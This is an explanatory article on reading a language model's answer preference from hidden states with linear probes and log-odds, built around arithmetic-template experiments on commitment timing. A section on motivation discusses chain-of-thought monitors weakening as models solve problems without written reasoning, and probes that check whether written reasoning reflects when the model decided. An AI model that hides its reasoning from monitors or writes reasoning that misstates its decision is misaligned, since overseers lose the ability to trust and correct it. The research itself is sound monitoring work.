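# Whether a language model's internal answer preference tracks its eventual output or the truth

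## What it means to read an answer from a hidden state

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. To compute each piece, it produces long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which users never see. For about a decade, researchers have trained small auxiliary models, called probes, to predict properties of a network's input or behaviour from these kinds of numbers. With language models, they sometimes try to predict which answer the model favours when its response to a question is only half finished. These predictions often succeed well before the answer appears in the text, but it is harder to determine what their success measures. The probe may have detected the answer the model is going to give, the right answer, or something that makes the model answer as it does. These are easy to confuse on questions that the model gets right.

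### From tokens to probabilities

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, so a 30-token question produces 960 hidden states, each a vector of 4,096 numbers.

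Each layer adds something to the vector it receives. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the hidden state after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

The first increment comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The second comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Because attention can't use later tokens, the hidden state at the plus sign in "47 + 38" can carry information about 47 but not about 38. Only the last token's hidden state can carry information about everything written so far, which is why so many probes use it.

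After the last layer the model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix. The result is one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The program running the model then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw, appends it to the text and starts again.

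These probabilities exist at every token, including tokens long before an answer is due. The model's answer preference partway through a response is therefore how probable it makes an ending in "yes" compared with an ending in "no". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, express this preference as log-odds, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and compute it directly from the model's probabilities without a probe. The preference depends on the hidden states of all the earlier tokens, since later tokens attend to them. An experiment has to show whether a single vector is enough to recover it.

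Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer; GPT-5 Thinking is the example in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). This text is part of the computation. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps the model can take between one token and the next, but an intermediate result that the model writes down becomes input for everything after it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes the chain of thought as working memory and argues that sufficiently long serial reasoning has to pass through it. Shorter reasoning does not have to, so a model may settle on an answer inside its layers while it is still writing out the problem.

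### What a linear probe does

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a way to study what the individual layers of a network contribute. To build one for answers, a researcher runs the model on many questions, stores the hidden state at a chosen token and layer, and attaches a label to each stored state. The model itself stays unchanged. Training then finds weights $w$ and an offset $b$ for the formula

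$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $g$ might squash the sum into a probability of "yes". For a numerical target such as the log-odds, the researcher can leave $g$ out. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a given state lies along it.

The labels, rather than the formula, determine what the probe is trained to predict. A researcher can label the same stored states with the right answers or with the answers the model went on to write, and will get two different probes if the two sets of labels differ enough.

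A probe has to be tested on questions it was not trained on. With 4,096 adjustable weights and 1,000 examples, a linear probe can generally fit even random labels, so its score on the training examples is worthless as evidence. Holding out random tokens is not enough, because neighbouring tokens in a response have similar hidden states and lead to the same final answer, so a probe trained on one is partly trained on the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep all the states from a response on the same side of the train-test split.

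Probes for yes/no labels are often scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. For numerical targets, the usual score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Neither score depends on where zero lies. Adding 3 to every log-odds a probe predicts would leave both scores unchanged, but could place many states that lean towards "no" on the "yes" side.

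A probe may score low because the information is missing or because the probe is too simple to extract it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tried to recover the first digit of a sum that a model was about to write. A probe that treated the digit as a point on a straight line performed very poorly, while one that treated it as an angle on a circle reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary linear probes were near chance at predicting the final answer in long chains of thought, while probes that pool the hidden states of many tokens did well.

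It is also unclear what can be inferred from a high score, a problem Belinkov raised in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). A high score shows that the information can be extracted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that this leaves open whether the model uses the information when it makes its decision.

### Four things that can come apart

Suppose someone asks a model whether 47 + 38 is greater than 52 + 31 and tells it to write out both sums before the verdict. The sums are 85 and 83, so the answer is yes. The model fails to carry the one, writes 75 for the first sum and 83 for the second, and ends with "Verdict: no". This example is invented, but Zhang and colleagues used questions of this form, and their model got 10 of 64 wrong.

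The **correct answer** is yes. Arithmetic settles it, and nothing the model does can change it.

The **eventual answer** is "no". It is specific to this response, since under random sampling a second attempt at the same question might end in "yes". An observer can't be certain of it until the model has written it.

The **answer preference** can move while the response is under way. Say that before the first sum the model slightly favours yes, and that the mistaken 75 turns it round:

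| Point in the response | Correct answer | Eventual answer | Answer preference (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sum | yes | no | yes, 60% |
| After "75" | yes | no | no, 80% |
| After "83" | yes | no | no, 98% |

The fourth item is the **state that causes the answer**. It has no column because it is part of the computation and has no yes-or-no value to use as a label. In this story, the most likely candidate is the set of hidden states at the token "75", which later tokens attend to when the model compares the two sums. If a researcher replaced them with states from a run in which the model had written 85, the verdict should change to yes. Only an intervention can establish that these states cause the answer, either by pushing hidden states in a chosen direction (steering) or by swapping in states from elsewhere (patching).

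A probe can match any one of the four and miss the rest. A probe that outputs yes at all three points in the table agrees with the truth but disagrees with the verdict at every point. It may not have found an opinion of the model's either, because the four numbers in the question have their values present in the hidden states, and a flexible enough probe could learn to add them itself. Sun and colleagues show that the correct answer and the model's answer can both be available at once. On a set of sums, half of which the model got wrong, separate probes recovered the first digit of each answer with over 90% accuracy.

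Another probe might output no from the beginning, when the model still leans towards yes. The probe could have learned from its training labels which problems the model tends to get wrong. If the model often drops the carry when the units digits add up to more than ten, a hidden state that encodes a 7 and an 8 in the units places lets the probe predict the mistake before the model makes it. The model's own probabilities at that token may not reflect this tendency at all.

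A probe for the preference would follow the last column, outputting yes and then no, so it would be wrong about the verdict at first and right later. Such changes also occur in practice. In a related task, where the model judged whether the sum of four numbers is even, Zhang and colleagues found that the preference changed sign about four times per response on average before the verdict appeared.

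Causation is the easiest of the four to lose. If some direction in the hidden state always moves with the preference but no later layer uses it, a probe can follow the preference perfectly along that direction, yet pushing the state along it would not change the verdict. A linear probe can also fail on the states that do decide the verdict, because they may hold the relevant number in a form it cannot extract, such as digits arranged on a circle.

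On easy questions, it is hard to tell whether a probe tracks the model's output or the truth, because the two usually match. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a probe that perfectly follows its output will also score 95% as a detector of truth. The output and the truth differ only on the 5% of questions the model gets wrong. Similarly, the model's internal preference and its eventual answer converge near the end of a response, which makes it hard to tell which of those the probe tracks. A high score on easy questions just before the model answers is therefore compatible with nearly every account of what the probe detects.

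### Why people want such readings

Developers increasingly rely on monitors, often other language models, to check an AI system's actions and written reasoning, but this works less well the more a model can do without writing anything down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Its accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than anticipated. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to institute figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes,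 while earlier models had managed at most about 6 minutes' worth. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI links this ability to base models that predict text more accurately, and expects chains of thought to become less informative as models scale. A reading from the hidden states might reveal a decision before the model writes it, or when it never writes its reasons. Such readings can also save money by shortening the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues used a probe to stop a model's reasoning once the answer looked settled, and saved up to 80% of the tokens on a set of mostly recall questions and 30% on a harder science set, with similar accuracy. A reading can also help check the written reasoning, by showing whether the model already favoured its answer while the text still presented the matter as open.

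These uses require different things from a probe. Catching an action before it happens requires a probe that predicts the model's eventual answer, right or wrong. One that tracked the truth instead would be misleading whenever the model was about to err. Flagging mistakes does require a probe that tracks the truth. Stopping early requires a preference that will not change again, which is a stronger condition than a confident one. Checking the written reasoning requires the most, because it involves a claim about causes. If a model favours "no" thirty tokens before it writes "no", those tokens may still have mattered, for instance by keeping the answer from changing back. Zhang and colleagues rightly decline to conclude from early preferences that the later text is unfaithful or irrelevant.

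A reading's usefulness for any of these purposes depends on whether it follows the model's output or the truth when the model is wrong. It also depends on whether the state the probe reads helps control the answer or only lets an observer predict it.

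## The log-odds of an answer: definition and what follows from it

Zhang and colleagues compute an answer's log-odds from the probabilities the model assigns to endings it could write immediately. They define this measure before training any probe, so they can check a probe's output against it.

### Building the measure

Let ξ stand for the model's state after some stretch of text, meaning all the hidden states it has computed so far. A continuation $y$ is a string of $T$ tokens that might come next. Its score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

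$$S(y \mid \xi) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(y_i \mid \xi, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The researcher feeds in the continuation $y$ token by token, records the probability the model gave to each token, and adds the logarithms of these probabilities to get the score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes exactly $y$ at this point.

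The same answer can have several wordings, or verbalizers. If Σ(a) is the set of verbalizers for answer $a$, the answer's score is the logarithm of their combined probability:

$$S(a \mid \xi) = \log \sum_{y \in \Sigma(a)} e^{S(y \mid \xi)}$$

Without this sum, different wordings of an answer would split its probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which express the same idea.

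A softmax over a fixed set of answers $A$ then makes their probabilities add up to 1:

$$P(a \mid \xi) = \frac{e^{S(a \mid \xi)}}{\sum_{a' \in A} e^{S(a' \mid \xi)}}$$

When the only answers are yes and no, this reduces to one number, the log-odds:

$$\delta = S(\text{yes} \mid \xi) - S(\text{no} \mid \xi), \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid \xi) = \sigma(\delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta}}$$

At a δ of 0, yes and no are equally likely. A δ of 1 gives yes a probability of 73%, a δ of 2 gives 88% and a δ of 4 gives 98%. Negative values favour no by the same amounts.

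In this invented example, the model is in the middle of its working, so it is unlikely to write the verdict line next. "Verdict" has a probability of 0.001, and the colon after it has a probability of 0.9. Each answer has two verbalizers.

| Continuation | Probability of last word | Probability of whole continuation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: yes | 0.80 | 0.000720 | −7.24 |
| Verdict: Yes | 0.08 | 0.000072 | −9.54 |
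| Verdict: no | 0.10 | 0.000090 | −9.32 |
| Verdict: No | 0.02 | 0.000018 | −10.93 |

The probabilities of the two yes wordings add up to 0.000792, for a score of −7.14, and those of the two no wordings add up to 0.000108, for a score of −9.13. P(yes) is therefore 0.88, and δ is 1.99, just short of the threshold of 2 that Zhang and colleagues use in their main experiments. If the researcher had counted only the lower-case wordings, δ would have been 2.08 and the state would have passed the threshold.

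All four endings together have a probability of less than one in a thousand. The softmax discards this total, so 88% is the model's preference among endings it will almost certainly not write yet. The probabilities of "Verdict" and the colon also cancel, because they appear in every row. When all the verbalizers share an opening like this, a researcher would get the same δ by pasting "Verdict:" after the unfinished text and comparing the probabilities of the next words. δ is then a graded form of forced answering, in which the researcher cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once.

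*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out that raw log-probabilities can favour short options, because every extra token lowers the score. For example, an extra token with a probability of 0.5 lowers it by 0.69. Evaluators often divide the score by length to compensate. Zhang and colleagues don't, because they want the probability of the whole continuation. They accept that δ may then depend partly on the length of the answer words.

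### Onset, commitment time and lead

To say when a preference settled, Zhang and colleagues first need a rule for when the answer becomes visible. They use a parser π, a fixed text-matching rule that looks for a final line such as "Verdict: no". If the response consists of tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$, answer onset is the first token at which the parser finds an answer:

$$\tau_{\text{onset}} = \min\{t : \pi(r_{1:t}) \text{ is defined}\}$$

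Now let $\delta_t$ be the log-odds after token $t$, $a_t$ the answer it favours, $a^*$ the eventual answer and γ the required margin. The commitment time is

$$\tau_{\text{commit}} = \min\{t < \tau_{\text{onset}} : a_t = a^*,\ |\delta_t| \ge \gamma,\ a_s = a^* \text{ for all } t \le s < \tau_{\text{onset}}\}$$

and the lead is $L = \tau_{\text{onset}} - \tau_{\text{commit}}$, in tokens.

The table gives invented δ values for every token in the earlier run, where the model compared 47 + 38 with 52 + 31, made an error at "75" and ended with "no". Each number counts as one token.

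| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | left | = | 75 | new line | right | = | 83 | new line | Verdict | : | no |
| δ | +2.1 | +0.4 | −1.4 | −1.2 | −2.3 | −1.7 | −3.9 | −3.6 | −4.5 | −6.0 | onset |

The eventual answer is no, so commitment requires a negative δ. At token 1 the margin is large enough, but it favours yes. δ turns negative at token 3 and stays negative, and the margin in favour of no first reaches 2 at token 5. The commitment time is therefore 5 and the lead is 6 tokens. The margin drops to 1.7 at token 6, but this doesn't change the result because only the sign has to hold after the commitment time. With γ = 1 the lead would be 8 tokens, and with γ = 3 it would be 4.

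The choice of parser also affects the lead. In Zhang and colleagues' parity task, the model writes "even" or "odd" on the fourth line and its verdict on the fifth. A person could read the answer from the fourth line, but the parser takes it from the fifth, so the tokens in between count towards the lead.

### More than two answers

With three or more answers, no single number can replace the list of scores, and "settled" could mean several things. Zhang and colleagues mention three criteria: the same answer stays on top, the top answer has a large margin over the runner-up, or the probabilities have low entropy (they are concentrated on few answers). These criteria can give different results. For example, a model that gives four answers 45%, 43%, 6% and 6% has lower entropy than one that gives them 45%, 19%, 18% and 18%, so it looks more settled by that measure. But its log-odds between the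 top two answers are only 0.05, against 0.86 for the second model.

In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) studied runs on multiple-choice questions about images that ended in a wrong answer. They scored the options at five checkpoints and placed commitment at the first checkpoint from which the chosen option stayed on top, by any margin. In their average curves, the wrong option took the lead a quarter of the way through the reasoning, with 0.285 against 0.266 for the correct one. That is a log-odds of about 0.07, which is very weak commitment compared with a threshold of 2.

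Open-ended questions have no list of answers to score. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence from the answer's first token. They placed commitment at the sentence that raised this confidence most. Two different answers may begin with the same token, as 12 and 15 do if the model reads digits one at a time, and the confidence is then the same for both. The team discarded runs where this happened.

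### When a linear readout has to work

At one position, arithmetic guarantees that a linear probe can recover the log-odds. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, set out the derivation. Suppose the model is about to write its answer, and each answer is a single token with one wording. Let $z$ be the final-layer hidden state after the model has rescaled it, and let $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ be the vectors for the two words in the model's output matrix. The logit for "yes" is the dot product $z \cdot u_{\text{yes}}$. Its log-probability is that logit minus a constant $C$, which comes from the softmax and is the same for every token. Subtracting removes it:

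$$\delta = (z \cdot u_{\text{yes}} - C) - (z \cdot u_{\text{no}} - C) = z \cdot (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})$$

The log-odds is a linear probe on $z$ with weights $u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}$. A researcher who trains a linear probe on $z$ at this position and gets a near-perfect score has only recovered part of the output matrix.

Small departures from these conditions make the result approximate. Before rescaling, the relation is linear except for the division by the vector's length, which is why *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a methods guide, calls the logit difference "mostly" linear. In models that only divide by length and multiply each coordinate by a fixed factor, the sign of δ is still an exact linear readout, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign. Including a second wording for each answer also breaks exact linearity, because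 the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms.

Many tokens earlier, the same formula applies to a vector that the probe never sees. If every verbalizer opens with "Verdict:", then

$$\delta_t = z' \cdot (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})$$

where $z'$ is the rescaled final state at the colon, after the researcher has appended "Verdict:" to the unfinished text. To compute $z'$, the model runs the added tokens through all its layers, using the hidden states of everything written so far. A probe at token $t$ gets only one of those states, perhaps from a middle layer. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that this one vector contains the outcome of the later computation, let alone in linear form. Recovering it anyway, as Zhang and colleagues did from layer 21 of a 36-layer model with correlations of around 0.95, is therefore an empirical finding.

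Even at the answer position, log-odds computed from a middle layer may not match the model's final log-odds, because later layers still add to the vector. The logit lens applies the output matrix directly to middle layers, so it relies on those layers already using roughly the same directions as the last one.

### What the definition settles in advance

None of the formulas for δ, onset, commitment or lead contains the correct answer. This is a choice, and other researchers have made the opposite one. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, force an answer at each step and place commitment at the first step where it is correct, even if the model changes its mind afterwards. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the answer must be correct at that step and at every later one. Applied to the run above,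 where the correct answer was yes, the rules give very different results:

| Rule for commitment | Result |
|---|---|
| Eventual answer favoured from here on, margin of 2 at this point | token 5 |
| Eventual answer favoured from here on, no margin | token 3 |
| First correct forced answer | token 1 |
| Forced answers correct from here on | never |

Under Parekh and Goyal's rule, everything after token 1 would count as superfluous, including the mistake that decided the verdict. Findings about "commitment" are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different rules. The choice of runs can also make results depend on which answer is correct. Scalena and colleagues compare each forced answer with the model's final answer, but keep only runs in which the reasoning made the correct answer much more probable.

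Even with the truth left out of the definition, agreement with the model's output isn't a finding, because the commitment time requires the preference to match the eventual answer from that point until onset. The last preference before onset therefore matches the answer in every run that has a commitment time. Zhang and colleagues report this agreement as 1.000 for the committed runs of their comparison task, including the ones with wrong answers, but no other value was possible. The lead is also positive by definition, since commitment has to come at least one token before onset, so an average lead above zero is not evidence of early commitment.

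Including the uncommitted runs changes little if the model uses greedy decoding, as it did in these experiments. When the model writes "no", that word was more probable than "yes", so δ at the last token before onset is usually negative. But suppose the next word is "no" with probability 0.40, "yes" with 0.35 and "Yes" with 0.10. The model writes "no", but the two yes wordings add up to 0.45, so δ is positive. This requires a near tie, so agreement at the final step should be close to 100%.

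Greedy decoding also makes it uninformative to cut a response in the middle, let the model continue from there, and check whether it reaches the same answer. It always will, because at each step the model has the same preceding text as before and so picks the same most probable token. The test would show the answer as "settled" at the first token of every response, whatever happened inside the model.

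In practice, a rerun is certain to give the same output only if the arithmetic is exactly the same. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, and between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed. Repeated runs within one format were identical. In one small model, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 where the runs diverged, compared with 5.9 at matched points in runs that stayed the same. A rerun may therefore end differently because of a rounding error at an unimportant word. Rounding also affects δ. Zhang and colleagues report an absolute error of 0.125 in a check of their scoring, so the sign of a δ of 0.1 is unreliable.

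Random sampling avoids the tautology. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes a method that draws many random continuations from each point in a response, runs each one to its final answer, and records how often each answer comes up. These frequencies estimate what the model will eventually answer. They can differ a lot from δ, which measures what the model would answer if it had to stop at that point, before finishing its working. A model that reliably adds four numbers will reach the right verdict from almost any point, so the share of correct endings could be near 100% from the first token while δ is still changing sign. Sampling also takes much more compute. The reference runs in *Forking Fast* (2026) use 1,000 samples at every position.

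### What can still be learned from δ

The definition does not determine some quantities, so measuring them can provide evidence. One is how often the sign of δ at a fixed early point, say ten tokens before onset, favours the eventual answer. This rate has to include all runs, committed or not, and its baseline is the share of the more common answer. The definition also leaves open the margin at that point and the number of sign changes along the way.

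The length of the lead is informative only when compared with the lead that random drift would produce. If δ drifted at random and never settled, it would still change sign for a last time, and the stretch after that could look like commitment. In a long symmetric random walk, the last sign change comes halfway through on average, and in about a fifth of walks it comes within the first tenth. The margin requirement would shorten these accidental leads, by an amount that depends on the size of the steps. Still, Zhang and colleagues' average lead of 17 tokens in parity responses of about 43 tokens is not long enough by itself to exclude drift. A lead that starts well before the written working reveals the answer would be more convincing evidence.

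The commitment time also depends on what happens later in the response, so it can't be computed while the model is still writing. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple live rule: stop as soon as |δ| is at least 2 and the last three available signs of δ agree. On the three parity conditions, the answer favoured at that point matched the eventual one only 51–52% of the time, which is about chance. The rule fired almost immediately, about 43 tokens before the verdict on average in the basic version. So |δ| often reached 2 before the model had computed anything, which suggests a standing lean towards one of the endings. It would be a mistake to read a δ of 2 here as 88% confidence in an answer. On the comparison task, the same rule predicted the eventual answer 95% of the time. In a follow-up run, rules tuned to each template were about 90–100% accurate on new responses, but three of the four fired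 only once the response was at least 65% complete.

### Why the wording matters

δ compares particular continuations, so changing them changes the quantity. Zhang and colleagues scored some states twice, with the full verdict line and with the answer word alone. The two scores correlated at 0.994 or higher in all four conditions. In one condition, however, they favoured different answers at 11% of the states, which a high correlation does not rule out.

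The effects can be much larger. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five models had already given and measured their probability after different lead-in texts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. The lead-in also changed the ranking of the answers, with the AUROC for telling right from wrong answers rising from 0.568 to 0.757, so subtracting a constant would not fix the problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports accuracy differences of up to 11% depending on whether the space before an answer letter belongs to the prompt or to the answer token. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent the answers that chat models go on to write. Scoring the full verdict line reduces that risk, because the line matches the format the model will use.

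Yes/no questions add a further complication, because a "yes" is at once a judgement about the question, a particular word, and often the option that the prompt lists first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these by reversing questions, option orders and labels for ten frontier models. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no", regardless of what "no" meant. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no such bias, but it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, regardless of which label stood for it.

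Reversing the question would similarly help with δ. Suppose δ is +3 when a model is asked whether the first sum is greater and +1 when it is asked whether the first sum is not greater, so the model says yes to both. If the pull towards yes adds to the preference, half the difference between the two values (1) is the preference for the first sum being greater, and half their total (2) is the pull. Zhang and colleagues' main conditions replace yes and no with "affirmative" and "negative" but never reverse the question, so a constant pull towards one verdict would remain in δ. The researchers therefore describe δ as a preference among specified wordings and do not claim that it measures a belief independent of those wordings.

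## Template experiments: recovering the log-odds from compact hidden summaries

Zhang and colleagues tested their measure on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model with 36 layers. They gave it arithmetic questions and a rigid answer format with the verdict on the last line, and computed δ after every token before the verdict. They then trained linear readouts to recover δ from the hidden states. The preference settled before the verdict in almost every run, and the readouts were accurate. But the format makes the model write most of the answer a line or two before the verdict, which weakens both results.

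### The four conditions

In the basic condition the model gets four numbers and has to say whether their sum is even. The prompt prescribes five lines, so a response looks roughly like this:

```
s1 = 47 + 38 = 85
s2 = 52 + 31 = 83
total = 85 + 83 = 168
parity = even
Verdict: yes
```

Two other conditions keep the parity question. One rewords the prompt and relabels the lines, so that the response ends in "Final answer = yes". The other keeps the original labels for the intermediate steps but ends in "Decision: affirmative" or "Decision: negative". In the fourth condition, the task is instead to determine whether the first two numbers add up to more than the last two. The model writes both sums, the gap between them and the comparison before it answers.

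The experiment had 352 runs and about 15,600 scored states, all using greedy decoding and model weights compressed to 4 bits. The model got every parity question right and 84% of the comparisons. The table below shows the leads in tokens, with the margin γ set at 2. The last column comes from a later, stricter replication.

| Condition | Runs | Mean answer onset | Mean lead | Median lead | Mean lead in replication |
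|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, basic | 96 | 43.1 | 17.4 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Parity, changed prompt | 96 | 53.8 | 19.7 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Parity, changed answer words | 96 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Comparison | 64 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 36 (correct runs) | 13.7 |

A stricter margin doesn't change the results much. With γ at 8 instead of 2, the mean leads are still 13.7, 15.3, 16.2 and 20.8 tokens.

### What is already on the page when the preference settles

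In the parity template, the model writes the total on the third line, and the total's last digit determines the verdict. That digit comes roughly ten tokens before the verdict word, and "even" or "odd" comes roughly five tokens before it, though the exact counts depend on how the tokenizer splits the labels. The median lead in the parity conditions is 9 or 10 tokens, so in about half of these runs the preference settled only once the model had written the total.

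The means are higher because some runs had much longer leads. In those runs, the model may have done the arithmetic in its layers before writing it out, or its initial preference may just have happened to be right. If the model starts every response leaning strongly towards yes, then on some questions where yes is correct, the preference will never change sign, and the definition will put the commitment time at the first token. If 22% of the basic runs had a lead of 43 tokens for this reason and the rest had a lead of 10, the mean would be about 17.

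Long leads that start early in the response to a parity question are probably coincidences. The simple live rule from the previous section usually fired at the start of these responses and did no better than chance, so strong early preferences carried almost no information about the verdict. Leads that start after the second sum are harder to dismiss as coincidences, because by then the model has both numbers it needs and may add their last digits before it writes the total.

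The replication supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues wrote templates that the parser could handle more reliably and scored the runs only after checking that it could read the outputs. The parser had already read every output in the main experiment, so the shorter leads can't come from discarding failed runs. Response length doesn't explain them either. In the basic condition, the average number of tokens before the verdict only fell from 43.1 to 42.7, while the lead fell from 17.4 tokens to 3.5. If the responses ended in the same two lines, δ settled just after the model wrote "even" or "odd", so a person reading along would have known the verdict slightly before δ settled.

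The researchers rightly conclude that the length of the lead depends on the template and is not a property of the model. But the parity results call for a stronger conclusion, because they give little evidence that the preference settles ahead of the written working at all.

The comparison task gives better evidence that the preference settles early. Half of the correct runs that committed had a lead of at least 36 tokens, and the verdict came after about 37, so in those runs the preference had settled before the model wrote either sum. The tasks plausibly differ because a model can often determine which of two sums is larger from the rough size of the numbers, whereas the parity of a total depends on the last digit of all four. The live rule was also far more accurate here, at 95%, but the strength of that result depends on how evenly the verdicts divided between yes and no, since a constant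 lean towards "yes" would be right as often as the model said yes.

Even this result was weaker in the replication. The model now answered all 64 comparisons correctly, and the mean lead fell to 13.7 tokens out of 42.6. The preference therefore settled about two thirds of the way through the output, by which point the model may already have written both sums.

A better test would use only the points before the text reveals the answer. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, ran this kind of control on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, as it moved through a small grid world described in text. They cut its reasoning at many points and forced a choice among four moves. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was the same when they kept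 only the points before the model first mentioned a move as its decision. This shows that the preference can strengthen without a written answer to copy. It doesn't show that most decisions settle before they appear in the text, because the late points that remain all come from decisions where the first mention came late. In the parity template, the equivalent test would measure how well δ at the last token before the total predicts the verdict.

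A model's early answer can also be right and still change later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found that models could sometimes give the correct answer straight from the prompt, but their accuracy fell as they worked through the calculation. The study counts a model as committed only from the point after which it gives no wrong answers, and by that rule models mostly committed near the end.

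### Stopping rules tuned to the template

The tuned rules did much better on parity questions than the simple live rule. Each tuned rule required a minimum margin, agreement across a set number of consecutive states, and completion of a minimum share of the response. Zhang and colleagues chose each one using some of the replication's runs and tested it on the rest.

| Condition | Test runs | Minimum margin | Minimum progress | Matches eventual answer | Mean tokens before verdict |
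|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, basic | 29 | 1 | 65% | 100% | 6.6 |
| Parity, changed prompt | 29 | 5 | 65% | 100% | 7.1 |
| Parity, changed answer words | 29 | 8 | 75% | 97% | 5.9 |
| Comparison | 19 | 5 | 35% | 89% | 18.1 |

These samples are small. A perfect score on 29 runs is compatible with a true rate as low as 88%, and 17 out of 19 with one as low as 67%. The minimum progress requirement is a bigger concern than the sample size. On average, the parity rules fired when the response was 85–89% complete, and by that point the text probably contains the total. A program that checked the last digit of the total, with no access to the model's probabilities, might do just as well, so the rules would have to beat that baseline. The requirement also depends on knowing roughly how long the response will be, which is possible here because the template fixes the length, but ordinary reasoning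 has no fixed length.

The parity rules fired earlier, on average, than the retrospective commitment times in the same replication. With the changed prompt, for example, the rule fired 7.1 tokens before the verdict, compared with 4.7 for commitment. The looser margin could explain this in the basic condition, but the other two rules required larger margins than the definition does. The likely explanation is that δ often favoured the right answer strongly, then crossed zero once more and came back. A live rule can fire before that last crossing, but the definition dates commitment after it.

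Stopping early on a steady answer is also risky outside templates. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) repeatedly interrupted a reasoning model on competition-style mathematics problems and asked for its current answer. At the first point where three consecutive answers agreed and the text showed no sign of hesitation, the answer was correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the model finished its reasoning. In 736 of 1,500 runs, the model gave a steady answer that it later abandoned.

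### Recovering δ from one vector

For the readouts, Zhang and colleagues used two hidden summaries: the last token's hidden state at layer 21, and the last token's states at several selected layers joined together. They fitted ridge regressions, which are linear probes with a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \sum_t (\delta_t - w \cdot h_t - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

$h_t$ is the hidden summary after token $t$, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because a hidden state has thousands of coordinates and neighbouring states are nearly identical. Over ten splits into training and test runs, the layer-21 readout's predictions correlated with δ at 0.955 in the basic condition, 0.950 with the changed prompt and 0.929 with the changed answer words. Combining several layers raised these correlations by less than 0.01. Training on as few as eight responses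 gave good results.

So a single vector from the middle of the network contains a good linear estimate of δ, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. The correlations are much weaker evidence of how early the estimate becomes good.

The reason is that δ varies far more at the end of a response than at the start. In the basic condition, the margin at the last token before the verdict averaged about 21. Consider a simplified example with many 43-token responses, where δ is randomly +3 or −3 for the first 33 tokens and then +20 or −20 for the last ten, depending on the verdict. A readout that outputs zero for the first 33 tokens and the exact value for the last ten would reach a correlation of 0.96. This is slightly higher than the real readout's correlation, even though the output would contain no information about the preference before the total was written.

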